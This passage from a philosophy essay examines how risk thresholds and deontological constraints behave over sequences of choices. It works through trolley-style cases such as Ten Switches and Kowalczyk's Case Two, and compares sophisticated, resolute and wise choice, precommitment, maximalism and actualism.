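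But the agent could have waited an hour and then pushed. The same person would have died, the same two would have lived, and nobody on the track would have been traumatised. So the agent has broken Sequential Pareto again, this time by looking ahead. (A resolute agent would wait and push at 13:00, but to do so they must kill someone they can now identify.)

The doubt about predicting how people behave after breaking their own rules does not arise here, because pushing at 12:00 ends the sequence. If waiting were permissible, the agent would reach 13:00 having done nothing wrong, and we could expect them to follow their principles and refuse to push. Waiting would then be worse for everyone than pushing at 12:00, so it would be wrong on the agent's own view.

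Hare's view has much the same problem. It allows the agent to push or not at 13:00. If the agent would decide by tossing a fair coin, waiting gives each of the three people in the suitcases a one in two chance of death, while pushing at 12:00 gives them a one in three chance. They would presumably want the agent to push early. On Setiya's view, pushing early is arguably permissible too, though not required.

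Ex-post deontologists avoid the problem in both cases because they would never push. So does anyone who applies a 5% threshold to the chance of killing at least one person. Kowalczyk argues against ex-post deontology with a different sequence of choices, the Timer Case.

### Changing information and accumulating risk

Ten Switches and Case Two are both problems about sequences, but the verdict changes for different reasons. In Ten Switches, small risks accumulate while the agent learns nothing. In Case Two, the only lethal act is a push that is certain to kill exactly one of A, B and C. The total risk from the push never changes, but its distribution does, as each person's chance of dying from it goes from one in three to either zero or certainty.

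A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for the other. A running total, for instance, has nothing to add up in Case Two. In Ten Switches, sophisticated choice keeps the series within the threshold, but it saves twenty people with the last two switches instead of a hundred with the fourth and seventh. Sequential Pareto condemns a course of action only if some alternative would be worse for nobody. It doesn't condemn this one, because the twenty would die if the agent pulled the fourth and seventh switches. Someone who objects to saving the twenty instead of the hundred has to accept that the larger number matters.

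### Could the agent really have waited?

A defender of sophisticated choice can deny that waiting and then pushing was available. A conscientious agent would refuse to push at 13:00, so they can't bring that outcome about by waiting. Sequential Pareto then doesn't apply. Kowalczyk replies that no external obstacle prevents the agent from pushing at 13:00. Gustafsson gives a fuller answer when he defends money pumps against philosophers who object that the candidate can't secure the three refusals needed to keep the full professorship without paying. He grants that paying the dean may be a sensible first choice. But the candidate's own preferences prevent them from securing the refusals, and the argument is meant to criticise those preferences.

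This answer applies only imperfectly to morality. A guest who refuses to lie about a friend's cooking may turn down a dinner invitation, even though going and lying would have pleased everyone more. We wouldn't conclude that the guest's honesty is flawed. A moral constraint is supposed to rule out some useful options, so people who accept one will sometimes have to plan around it.

Case Two is a more serious problem than this, because the agent still kills someone, and the person who falls at 12:00 is the same person who would have fallen at 13:00. It is as if the guest went to the dinner and praised the food before tasting it, to avoid having to lie about it afterwards. A deontologist can reasonably say that a forbidden option does not count as available, but would still have to explain why the constraint counts so much more heavily against the later push than against the earlier one.

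### Reasons not to find out

The explanation would have to be that the agent knows more at 13:00. Like the agent who covers the warning light in Ten Switches, this agent avoids learning something they consider morally important, and here other people are certain to be worse off as a result.

In ordinary decision theory, free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, because the agent can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic proof in 1967. Good's result doesn't cover Case Two, because the agent will use the information to apply a different standard. At 12:00 they want to give everyone the best chance of survival, but they know that at 13:00 they will refuse to.

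Kowalczyk mentions one good reason to avoid some information, which is that it might make something bad seem unlikely when it is actually the case. The agent doesn't face that risk at 13:00, because they will see who is in each suitcase. Hare argues that a better-informed later self need not give good advice to an earlier self, because knowing more about the people involved makes the options harder to compare. Kowalczyk answers that this might justify ignoring the later self's advice, but the agent in Case Two goes further and prevents themselves from becoming better informed.

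An examiner who covers the names on exam papers avoids bias by hiding something irrelevant to the marks. Not knowing who is on the footbridge may also help the agent to be fair, but ex-ante deontologists cannot say that the person's identity is irrelevant, because on their view knowing it makes the difference between a required push and a forbidden one. If it is irrelevant, the agent should push in Transparent Footbridge too.

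A more promising reply is that, before acting, the agent may owe it to people to judge each person's prospects by the best information available. Information that will arrive within the hour without effort or loss is perhaps close enough to available, in which case the agent would have no good justification for pushing at 12:00. Kowalczyk replies that it matters that the information hasn't arrived yet, and strengthens the point by changing the case so that the agent can commit at 12:00 to pushing at 13:00, and a genuinely random device reshuffles the suitcases in between. Arguably, there is then no fact at 12:00 about who will be on the footbridge, so the agent isn't ignoring anything they could have found out by looking harder.

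### Justifying every step

The philosopher Johann Frick proposes a condition on plans that leads to similar verdicts. As a contractualist, he thinks an act is right only if we can justify it to each person it affects. On his ex-ante version, we justify a risky act by the prospects it gives each person when we perform it. Rüger (2018) explains the view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The third would fully protect 999,000 children and do nothing for the other thousand, whom we can already identify. Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first, and the first to the third. About a thousand children will probably die under the second vaccine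 too, but every child has good reason to accept the gamble.

As it stands, this approach might justify choosing someone at random and later doing something terrible to that person, because everyone could benefit in advance from such a policy. Frick's decomposition test rules this out by requiring that we be able to justify each act in a procedure to everyone at the time we perform it. Kowalczyk notes the test's similarity to sophisticated choice. In Case One, pushing until the trolley arrives fails the test, because by 13:00 the agent can no longer justify pushing to the person on the footbridge. In Case Two, waiting and then pushing fails for the same reason. But pushing at 12:00 seems to pass, because it is a single act that the agent can justify to everyone at the time. If so, the test rules out the less harmful of two ways of killing the same person and allows the more harmful one.

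Rüger's variations on the vaccine case make this less fanciful. Suppose the third vaccine is certain to fail for a thousand children, but a computer failure has erased the test results that identify them. Each child's prospects are now the same as with the second vaccine, so Frick's view permits using the third. Now suppose only the first and third vaccines are available, engineers will restore the records tomorrow, and rushing the third vaccine out today would give every child a sore arm. An official who looked ahead would know that they would have to switch to the first vaccine once the records showed which children the third would fail. So they would rush the third out today, even though waiting a day and then using it would have saved the same children without the sore arms. Frick allows officials to act without identifying the children when the test would be very expensive, but that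 exception does not apply when the results are about to arrive for free.

Rüger rejects the distinction between known and unknown victims. In another case, a villain holds twenty-six hostages in glass boxes and makes the agent choose the target. One option is the only box made of ordinary glass, where the shot would kill the person inside. The other is the remaining twenty-five boxes, whose thicker glass would stop the bullets but leave those hostages slightly disfigured. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one in twenty-six chance of being in it. If full health has a value of 10, life with the disfigurement 9.5 and death 0, shooting at the weak box gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, against 9.52 for the alternative, so Frick's view favours the killing. Rüger can't see why it should matter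 that the glass is opaque. If it were about to turn clear, an agent who looked ahead would have to tell the villain to shoot before it did.

The decomposition test does not help with accumulating risks. If we can justify one pull in Ten Switches to everyone it affects, we can justify all ten, one at a time.

### The same problem for moral options

Views without constraints can run into a similar conflict if they include moral options, which are permissions to do less than the best. For example, most people think that someone may keep their own leg even if giving it up would save a stranger's life, and that they may also choose to give it up.

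Suppose a drone is carrying one dose of medicine to the nearer of two cabins in a snowstorm. The agent, in one cabin, needs the dose to save a leg, and a stranger in the other needs it to stay alive. Nobody knows which cabin is nearer. The agent could redirect the drone to the farther cabin. Doing this while the snow is falling would be wrong, because each person would still have a 50% chance of getting the dose, but it would arrive later and whoever received it would suffer for longer.

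Suppose the agent can redirect the drone only after the snow clears, when they will know which cabin is nearer. If the agent's cabin is nearer, they may redirect the drone to save the stranger. If the stranger's cabin is nearer, they may redirect it to save their own leg. So they may redirect the drone either way, but an agent who plans to do this gives both people a worse prospect than one who plans to leave the drone alone.

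An agent who looks ahead may again accept a loss to avoid learning. Suppose they can fix the drone's course now, which causes a short delay. If they wait until the snow clears, they expect to be equally likely to redirect the drone or leave it alone, so waiting brings an even chance of a long delay. If the long delay is bad enough, fixing the course now is better for both of them. But if the agent had waited and then left the drone alone, the drone would have reached the same cabin sooner.

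## Can an agent bound by constraints commit itself to a plan?

Agents who look ahead treat their own later choices as fixed and plan around them. In Ten Switches, they leave the fourth and seventh switches alone because they expect to pull the ninth and tenth. An agent who uses resolute choice avoids this by choosing the best plan at the outset and keeping to it, even where a fresh judgement would favour something else.

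An example from the economist Peter Hammond, discussed by Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, separates the three ways of choosing. Someone would most like to try an addictive drug while it is still harmless and then stop. Failing that, they would rather never start, and the worst result would be addiction. But once they have started, they will want to carry on. A myopic chooser tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes addicted. A sophisticated chooser never tries it. A resolute chooser tries it and then stops, which is the best result if they can manage it. (Plenty of addicts presumably began with the same plan.)

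### Two ways to be resolute

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in the 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. On McClennen's account, the agent's evaluation at the first choice settles the later choices. The agent adopts a plan and later acts on it because they adopted it.

The economist Mark Machina had described an agent in 1989 who behaves in much the same way but need not have adopted any plan. At each choice, this agent considers the whole decision tree, including the risks they have already run and the chance outcomes that could have occurred but didn't.

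Suppose you draw a ball from an urn containing 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If it is orange, you win nothing. If it is white, you choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, planning to take the million gives you an 11% chance of $1 million, and planning to gamble gives you a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people prefer the plan to gamble. Suppose you do too, but you would take the million if someone offered you the same choice without the draw. If only the future mattered, you would drop your plan as soon as you drew a white ball. Machina thought you could reasonably go ahead with the gamble. As Lotito explains, the 89% chance of winning nothing is a risk you have "borne", and it remains relevant after the draw.

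In Ten Switches, both forms of resolve lead to the same result. The best plan within the 5% threshold is to pull only the fourth and seventh switches, which saves a hundred people at a risk of 3.96%. The agent follows this plan and refuses the other eight switches, which leaves eighty people unsaved, although a fresh judgement would allow the agent to pull any one of them. At the eighth switch, for example, pulling would save ten people at a 2% risk. McClennen's agent refuses because the plan was to stop after the seventh. Machina's agent refuses because the first two pulls already carried a risk of 3.96%, and a third would raise it to 5.88%. A running total would also rule out a third pull, but it would have let the agent pull the first two switches in the series and then ruled out the fourth and seventh.

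The two forms give different answers when the agent didn't plan. Suppose a distracted agent pulls the first two switches before noticing the other eight. McClennen's agent has no plan to keep, so they can adopt one now and pull the fourth and seventh switches, bringing the total risk to 7.8%. Machina's agent has already borne a 3.96% risk, so they must leave the remaining switches alone and let the hundred people die. Both answers are uncomfortable, because an agent who wants to pull more switches does better on McClennen's version by not thinking ahead, and on Machina's a hundred people die because the agent was briefly careless.

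### Holding back and going ahead

In Ten Switches, sticking to the plan only ever requires the agent to leave a switch alone. The threshold rule permits each pull but doesn't require it, so refusing is never wrong, even if the agent judges the choice afresh. Two Skiers is harder because the agent may have a duty to take each shot. If so, an agent who resolves to stop after one fails to rescue ten people they have a duty to save, although holding back doesn't kill anyone.

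The case is different when a plan requires the agent to go ahead after learning something. Suppose the fourth switch has the warning light described earlier. Pulling whatever the light shows is certain to save fifty people. The risk is 2% judged from the start, but 20% if the light shows red. Pulling only on green carries no risk but may mean abandoning the fifty. An agent who wants the plan that saves the most people within the threshold will choose to pull on either colour. If the light then shows red, a resolute agent must take a risk four times the threshold. Machina's agent can point to the nine in ten chance that the light would have been green, but that does not reduce the 20% risk the bystander now faces.

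A defender might reply that a red light is new information, and that dynamic consistency rules out only changes of plan that new information doesn't explain. But the agent knew from the start that the light might show red, and planned for it. If learning something they had planned for released them from the plan, resolve could not help in Kowalczyk's Case Two either.

In that case, a resolute ex-ante deontologist waits until 13:00, when everyone knows who is on the footbridge, and then pushes the lever. Judged at noon, this plan is better for everyone than any alternative. The agent also has no reason to avoid finding out who is where. But at 13:00 the agent has to kill a known person, say A, who would certainly live if the agent did nothing.

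The table shows how each way of choosing works in the two cases. Lotito identifies the assumption that each one gives up.

| Way of choosing | Assumption given up | Ten Switches | Case Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Dynamic consistency | Keeps replanning and may pull all ten | Waits, then refuses to push; two people die |
| Sophisticated | Reduction | Pulls the last two and saves twenty | Pushes at noon; one person dies and two are traumatised |
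| Resolute | Separability | Pulls the fourth and seventh and saves a hundred | Waits, then pushes; one person dies |

### Thomson's exception

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a killing of this kind in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), in a passage that Kowalczyk quotes. Thomson accepted a general prohibition on killing one person to save others, but made an exception under three conditions. The person who would be killed and the people who would be saved must all belong to the same group. It must once have been to every member's advantage that one of them, whoever it turned out to be, would later be killed. The only change since then must be that it is now clear who that person is.

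The exception covers Case Two, because at noon the plan was in the interest of all three, but it doesn't cover Transparent Footbridge, where everyone has always known who is in which suitcase. So Thomson could accept the push that saves two people in Case Two and still forbid pushing someone off a bridge in the standard case.

A's position in Case Two is like that of someone who has lost a fair lottery. At noon, A stood to gain from the plan as much as B and C did. If losers could withdraw once they knew the result, the lottery would save nobody, because the loser always has a reason to withdraw. Kowalczyk mentions that someone proposed a "survival lottery" for Allied bombers in the Second World War.

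But Thomson's exception depends on what was to A's advantage, whether or not A agreed to it. Volunteers who draw lots have accepted the chance of losing, whereas A may never have heard of the plan. This seems a serious gap, because people can refuse gambles that would be good for them.

It also matters whether being killed as a means is worse than dying in an accident. Thomson thought that dying because someone has seized you for your organs is worse than dying of organ failure after a long illness. But in Case Two the plan halves each person's chance of death, so it would be against their interests only if being killed to stop the trolley were more than twice as bad for them as dying under it, which is hard to believe.

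McClennen's agent can tell A that refusing to push would mean going back on a plan. Machina's agent can say that, judged by what anyone knew at noon, refusing would have given everyone, including A, worse prospects. Kowalczyk concentrates on the second answer because it is less inward-looking. A has little reason to care whether the agent keeps a resolution.

### How much of the past should count?

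Kowalczyk raises three objections to resolute ex-ante deontology. The first is that it makes too much depend on the distant past. Suppose you foresaw in 1990 that you would one day face a Transparent Footbridge case involving A, B and C, and in 2020 you face it, with A on the footbridge. If you didn't foresee who would be where, then in 1990 it was in everyone's interest that you would push, so the view implies that you should push now. If you did foresee who would be where, it implies that you shouldn't. It is hard to believe that A's life could depend on how detailed your prediction was thirty years earlier.

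One reply is that your ignorance in 1990 didn't give anyone a chance of anything. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it can be reasonable to care about how we distribute chances among people, but they mean objective probabilities, not degrees of belief. Case Two includes a real shuffle, and before it each of the three had a chance of ending up on the track. A resolute deontologist could limit the exception to people who once had a chance of this kind, and then your prediction in 1990 would make no difference.

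The reply doesn't fully remove the influence of the distant past. If someone had drawn lots in 1990 to decide who would be on the footbridge and sealed the result in an envelope, A's life would still depend on a draw from thirty years ago. Perhaps this isn't so strange, since if two sisters drew lots in 1990 for a painting they would inherit in 2020, the loser couldn't reasonably demand another draw. But she would lose only a painting, and we might think that no draw, however recent, could settle whether someone may kill her.

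The second objection is that there is no obvious limit on how far back we should look. In many cases that now look like Transparent Footbridge, the three people may have had equal prospects at some earlier time, either before the shuffle or before anyone knew who would be near the railway that day. Far enough back, their position resembles the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Behind the veil, almost everyone would prefer a rule that kills one person to save two. Thomson's exception could then cover most of the killings that the constraint was supposed to forbid.

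We might start from the moment the threat arose or the moment the agent first faced the decision. Either would work for Case Two, but it is unclear why A should be protected if the trolley started rolling just after the shuffle and not if it started just before. McClennen's form has a better stopping point, since it counts only plans the agent actually adopted, but it gives A less of a justification. Machina's form gives A a reason that takes A's own interests into account, but it has no natural limit. The lack of a limit matters less in Ten Switches, because the agent knows from the start that the ten switches are coming, and the first switch is a natural place to begin.

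The third objection is that the view undermines the intuitions that lead people to deontology. Most people feel sure that it is wrong to throw a bystander in front of a trolley to save two others. But if resolute ex-ante deontology is true, throwing him may be right, because a plan to do so might once have been in everyone's interest. We could no longer trust our reaction to the case without knowing its history.

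This objection seems weaker than the other two. When people judge the standard case, they presumably don't imagine that the bystander has just lost a lottery, and the description could rule this out explicitly. Deontologists already accept that history, such as who started a fight, can affect whether a killing is wrong. The exception is still unusual, because A hasn't done anything to lose the protection of the constraint. An agent on a real bridge should therefore need strong evidence that the exception applies.

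The compromise views of Hare and Setiya still face these objections when the agent is resolute, because the right act at 13:00 still depends on how far back the agent looks. A resolute follower of Hare must push if pushing was ever in everyone's interest, and otherwise may push or not. A resolute follower of Setiya may push if it was ever in everyone's interest, and otherwise must not.

### Binding oneself in advance

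Precommitment can lead to the same result as resolve without requiring willpower later. A resolute agent could abandon the plan but doesn't, while an agent who precommits makes abandoning it impossible or attaches a penalty to it. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Gustafsson points out that precommitment requires an extra option at the start. Odysseus could choose to be tied up, but without a rope he would have had to rely on self-control.

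In Ten Switches, the agent could disable every switch except the fourth and seventh. This doesn't kill anyone, and has the same result as refusing the other eight when they come. If the agent may refuse to pull a switch, it is hard to see why they may not refuse early. The disadvantage is that they can't change course if a risk disappears. Suppose the bystander at the eighth switch walks away, so that pulling it would save ten people at no risk. A resolute agent could still pull it without defeating the purpose of the plan, which was to limit the risk of killing someone, but an agent who had disabled the switch could not.

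Precommitment is more troubling in Case Two. Suppose the agent can set a machine at noon to push the lever at 13:00, and nobody can then stop it. Setting the machine is a single act that is in everyone's interest at noon, so ex-ante deontology recommends it. A sophisticated agent would use the machine instead of pushing at noon, because the machine kills the same person and spares the other two an hour of screaming. The machine therefore gives the same result as resolve, but the agent never has to push someone they can identify.

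Lotito describes McClennen's principle that it makes no difference whether an agent carries out a plan step by step or sets a machine at the start to perform every step. A resolute chooser accepts this principle, but a sophisticated ex-ante deontologist can't, because they would set the machine and yet refuse to perform the same steps by hand.

Setting the machine can violate the constraint even though the death comes later, just as giving someone slow poison is still killing them. If everyone could see at noon that A was on the footbridge, setting the machine would be a way of killing A, and ex-ante deontology would forbid it. Ex-ante deontology permits the agent to set the machine in Case Two only because the agent doesn't yet know whom it will kill. An ex-post deontologist, who thinks it wrong to push at noon, should think it equally wrong to set the machine.

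Now suppose the machine has a stop button, and at 13:00 the agent sees A on the footbridge and has to decide whether to press it. Since the agent set the machine, they can hardly claim that leaving it running merely allows A to die. If they judged the situation afresh, they would presumably have to stop the machine. To get the benefit of precommitment, they must make sure at noon that there is no stop button, which means giving up their last chance to spare A. Odysseus told his crew to ignore his pleas because he knew they would be foolish, whereas the agent in Case Two would have to ignore a plea that was right by their own standards.

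The agent could also bind themselves instead of using a machine. Suppose a hypnotist can make the agent push at 13:00, whatever they think by then. It is more plausible to treat visiting the hypnotist as a way of bringing about the death, and to judge the visit by what the agent knows at the time, than to treat it as innocent because the push comes later. If constraints applied only to what the agent is doing now, an agent could arrange at noon to kill someone they had already identified without doing anything wrong at noon.

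On that view, binding oneself to push in Case Two isn't a violation for an ex-ante deontologist, even though pushing freely at 13:00 would be. The same person dies at the same time either way. Someone who can't accept this difference has a reason to adopt Thomson's exception, which also permits the push at 13:00. They could also avoid the difference by giving up the permission to push at noon.

### Intending to do what one will have reason not to do

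Without a machine or a hypnotist, the agent who waits at noon has to intend to push at 13:00. It isn't obvious that they can form that intention if they expect to judge pushing wrong when the time comes.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka raised the general problem in 1983 with the toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money will arrive in the morning, and you can keep it even if you never drink. You may not use a hypnotist or arrange any outside incentive to drink.

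Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink, you can expect not to, and it is hard to intend something you are confident you won't do. So a person who always chooses the best act at the time seems unable to win the money.

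The philosopher David Gauthier, like McClennen, replied that you should drink. On their view, being rational means deliberating in the way that serves you best overall, which may not mean choosing the best act on each occasion. People who stick to plans they did well to adopt can form the intention, win the million and drink, and they end up better off than people who reconsider. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because the person drinking the toxin gets nothing for it.

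Gustafsson objects that Gauthier's reasoning is compelling when the agent adopts the plan but not when they have to carry it out. Tonight, you are comparing a million dollars plus a day's illness with no money. By tomorrow afternoon, your choice can no longer affect whether you get the money, so you are comparing the million plus the illness with the million alone.

In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) makes a related point about resisting temptation. If an agent's preferences are the standard for judging their choices, it can't be rational to act against those preferences for the sake of a plan. But if the standard is something more basic, such as the desires behind the preferences, a passing preference may misrepresent it. The agent can then usually resist the temptation for that reason, without any special argument for resolve.

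The agent in Case Two faces a similar dilemma. If the agent is right at 13:00 that pushing is wrong, having planned to push doesn't justify killing A. If the agent is mistaken, they should push because pushing is right, and the plan adds no justification. To escape this dilemma, a resolute deontologist has to show that what happened at noon changes what is right at 13:00. Thomson's exception is an attempt to show this, but merely pointing out that the agent had made up their mind is not.

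Case Two is in one way easier than the toxin puzzle, because pushing at 13:00 saves two lives, whereas drinking the toxin achieves nothing. But people who drink the toxin harm only themselves, and they have gained a million dollars. In Case Two, A bears all the harm of the plan, and A's only benefit from it was a chance that A has already lost.

The fairness of that chance may still matter. Machina defended attention to the past with a version of Diamond's example, in which a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Gustafsson replies that this doesn't show that the past matters in its own right, because a child getting a treat fairly is a different outcome from the same child getting it unfairly. A resolute deontologist could accept this and say that, in Case Two, killing A after a fair lottery is likewise a different outcome from killing A without one. They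 would still have to explain why the fairness of the lottery is enough to permit a killing.

### Wise choice

Other views of what a plan can do are more modest. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that a planner is under rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and should also consider how they will see matters at the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week, they can earn $10,000 by moving up one setting, but they can never permanently go back. They can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so moving up always looks worthwhile, but the highest settings are agonising. Someone who foresees this should plan to stop at a low setting and keep to the plan, because they would otherwise regret it.

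An absolutist who pulled all ten switches would have a similar reason for regret, since they would have run an 18.3% risk while believing that any risk above 5% was forbidden. A person who cared only about the number of lives saved might have no regrets. The test gives much less support to pushing at 13:00 in Case Two. An agent who refused might later wish they had pushed at noon, but they wouldn't regret sparing A if they still thought it wrong to kill someone they could identify.

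A firm plan may not be necessary in the first kind of case. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman consider someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. No single extra second prevents them from finishing, but enough of them together will. They don't need to choose a stopping time in advance, provided they stop early enough. Similarly, an agent could stay within the threshold in Ten Switches by refusing enough switches as they came. But to save a hundred people, the agent would have to keep their two pulls for the fourth and seventh switches, which takes some planning.

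Gustafsson attributes a different modest view, the Conservative Approach, to Wlodek Rabinowicz. On this approach, an agent follows an adopted plan unless they prefer to do something else. If we replace preferences with moral requirements, the agent should follow the plan unless a fresh judgement forbids it. That is enough for Ten Switches, where a fresh judgement permits the agent to leave every switch alone, but not for Case Two, where a fresh judgement forbids the push. Gustafsson doubts that abandoning a plan is irrational when the agent has no preference either way, because the reason for adopting it may have lapsed. In Ten Switches, however, the agent plans to stop after two pulls to limit the total risk, which a third pull would still raise.

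Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* proposes "wise choice", which combines foresight with the possibility that an agent's preferences will adjust to what has happened earlier. It rejects the separability assumption of sophisticated choice, which rules out such adjustment, and the assumption of resolute choice that carrying out a plan in steps is equivalent to choosing the same plan all at once.

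A wise agent in Ten Switches would ask whether, after pulling the fourth and seventh switches, they would stop because of the risk they had already taken. If so, they could safely follow the best plan. If they expected to keep pulling switches, they would need to disable some of them or choose a plan that took the later pulls into account.

In Case Two, a wise agent would ask at noon what they would think at 13:00. If they expected to see A as the loser of a fair lottery, and to consider that a good enough reason to push, they could wait. If they expected to see A only as someone they must not kill, two people would die if they waited, so they would have the sophisticated agent's reason to push at noon. Wise choice can help the agent predict which view they will hold, but not decide which view is right.

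## Should the whole plan be judged before its steps?

Keeping to a plan is one way to make an agent's steps agree with it. A more radical way is to deny that the steps have any moral status of their own. We would first decide which whole courses of action are permissible, and a single step would be permissible only if it belonged to one of them.

### How permission passes down

Portmore (2015), in *Morality, Rationality, and Performance Entailment*, defends a general view of this kind, called maximalism. It starts from the fact that doing one thing can entail doing another, as baking an apple pie entails baking a pie. An option is maximal if the agent has no more specific option that entails it. Baking an apple pie isn't maximal for someone who could also bake one and take it to the new neighbours. Maximalism makes two claims:

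- A maximal option is permissible exactly when it has some feature F, which depends on the moral theory. For a utilitarian, F might be maximising utility.
- Any other option is permissible exactly when some more specific permissible option entails it, and that is what makes it permissible.

Suppose a demon will kill you and everyone you love if you bake a pie and eat some of it, or if you bake one and eat none. Baking a pie is then wrong, because neither way of continuing is acceptable.

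An absolutist could let F be the threshold rule. At the start of Ten Switches, each maximal option specifies what the agent does at all ten switches, and the permissible ones are those with at most two pulls. Each switch is pulled in ten of these, once alone and once with each of the other nine, so pulling it is permissible. If the agent must also choose the best permissible option, they must pull the fourth and seventh switches, and pulling any other is wrong from the start.

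Maximalism also removes the conflict of duties in Two Skiers. A maximalist can say that the agent ought to shoot exactly one skier and may choose which, so neither shot is a duty by itself. Agglomeration still holds, because neither shot is right if the agent also takes the other.

Maximalism runs into a problem once the agent has acted. Portmore's *Maximalism and Rational Control* (2015) adds that an option must be under the agent's control at the time. Someone who has been to Europe no longer has the option of never going. Similarly, an agent who has pulled the first two switches can choose only what to do about the other eight. If F counts only the risk still to come, pulling the third and fourth passes at 3.96%, and the agent can go on replanning just as the myopic agent did. Maximalism doesn't rule this out, because it explains how a step gets its status from a plan but not where the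 plan begins. To prevent it, F has to include risks the agent has already run, or the agent has to keep to the original plan.

### Professor Procrastinate

What an agent can control also depends on how they will behave later. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) imagined Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book, is the best person to do it, and has the time. The best result would be for Procrastinate to accept and write the review. But after accepting, Procrastinate would keep putting it off, although nothing would stop the professor from writing it. The book would then go unreviewed, which is worse than if Procrastinate had declined.

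According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), possibilists think Procrastinate ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action available. Actualists think Procrastinate ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than accepting would.

Possibilism looks worse as the stakes rise. Suppose someone will die if Procrastinate accepts but doesn't write the review. Accepting then seems reckless if Procrastinate knows they won't write it. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, but a conditional obligation to decline if they won't write. Perhaps a friend should advise Procrastinate to decline, but possibilists can treat this advice as useful though false. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares it to advising a child who always does the opposite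 of what we say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell the child to turn right.

But actualism lets people escape obligations by being disposed to act badly. *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* (Timmerman and Swenson 2019) adapts a case about Tammy, who has caught a stray cat. She could let it go and never hurt it. But if she let it go, she would catch it again and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortured it for five minutes now, she would leave it alone afterwards. Actualism implies that she ought to torture it now.

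We can give Ten Switches the same structure. Suppose the agent knows that if they pull the fourth switch, they will get carried away and pull all the later ones too, for a total risk of 13.2%, and that if they leave the fourth, they will leave the rest. A possibilist would tell them to pull it, because they could then pull only the seventh and stop. An actualist would tell them to leave it, though a hundred people would then die whom a more reliable agent could have saved. Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, propose a hybrid view with two moral "oughts". We could then say that the agent ought in one sense to pull the fourth and seventh switches, and in another sense to leave both.

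Portmore's own answer depends on whether a resolution made now would work. If resolving now to write the review would ensure that Procrastinate writes it, then accepting with that resolution is an option, and Procrastinate must take it. If no present resolution would help, accepting and writing isn't an option. Portmore compares this second case to a five-year-old at a keyboard. The child can press each key needed to type out a cure for cancer, but he has no control over whether he types the cure, so he has no obligation to type it.

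This seems right about the child, and fairly plausible about Procrastinate, but it has an awkward result for a risk threshold. Suppose an agent will pull every later switch whatever they resolve now. If we count those later pulls, leaving the first switch alone carries a 16.6% risk and pulling it carries an 18.3% risk. Both exceed the threshold, so nothing the agent can do is permissible. If we instead treat the later pulls as beyond the agent's control and leave them out, pulling the first switch carries only a 2% risk, and so does pulling each of the others when its turn comes. An agent with no self-control may then pull all ten, while an agent who can stop has to stop after two, and it would be strange to allow people more risk because they can't be relied on to keep the constraint.

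### From choices to sequences to outcomes

Wu separates three questions that are easy to run together: what an agent should do at a particular choice, which sequence of choices they should make, and which final outcome they should pick if someone offered it to them directly. The answers can differ even when there is no risk. Suppose we should save twenty arms rather than one life, and twenty fingers rather than one arm, but one life rather than any number of fingers. An agent then faces three choices between islands, each with different inhabitants:

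| Day | One island | The other island |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life |

On each day, the agent should save the island in the last column. In total, this saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. But choosing the island in the middle column each day would have saved exactly twice as many of each, and in a single choice between the two totals, the agent should clearly choose the larger one.

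Even if each choice is permissible, we need three more principles to conclude that the final outcome is permissible. The next table applies them to Ten Switches.

| Principle | What it implies in Ten Switches | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| A choice in a series has the same status as a similar choice made alone | If one pull is permissible, so is each of the ten | Maximalists who count past risk |
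| If every choice is permissible, so is the sequence | The agent may make all ten pulls | Tenenbaum, for whom a series can be wrong by itself |
| If a sequence is permissible, so is choosing its outcome directly | The agent may pull a master switch with an 18.3% risk | Tarsney, whose Minimalism applies the threshold only within a choice |

So we can say without contradiction that each pull is permissible and the sequence is not, but we have to give up the second principle. Wu thinks that principle fits whether we look at a series choice by choice or as a whole. Wu is more suspicious of combining the first principle with the third, since the first makes sense when we assess a choice on its own merits and the third when we care about the whole sequence.

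Horton, whose argument Wu is answering, objects to both perspectives. Suppose that on Monday the agent could also save all three islands in either column at once. Someone who judges choice by choice should then save the middle column at once, but should save the last column one island at a time if that extra option is unavailable. Suppose instead that the agent has a weak heart and may not live until Tuesday. Someone who judges the whole plan then has to choose between two lives and forty arms partly on the basis of the agent's health. Wu replies that each of Horton's objections relies on the perspective he attacks in the other.

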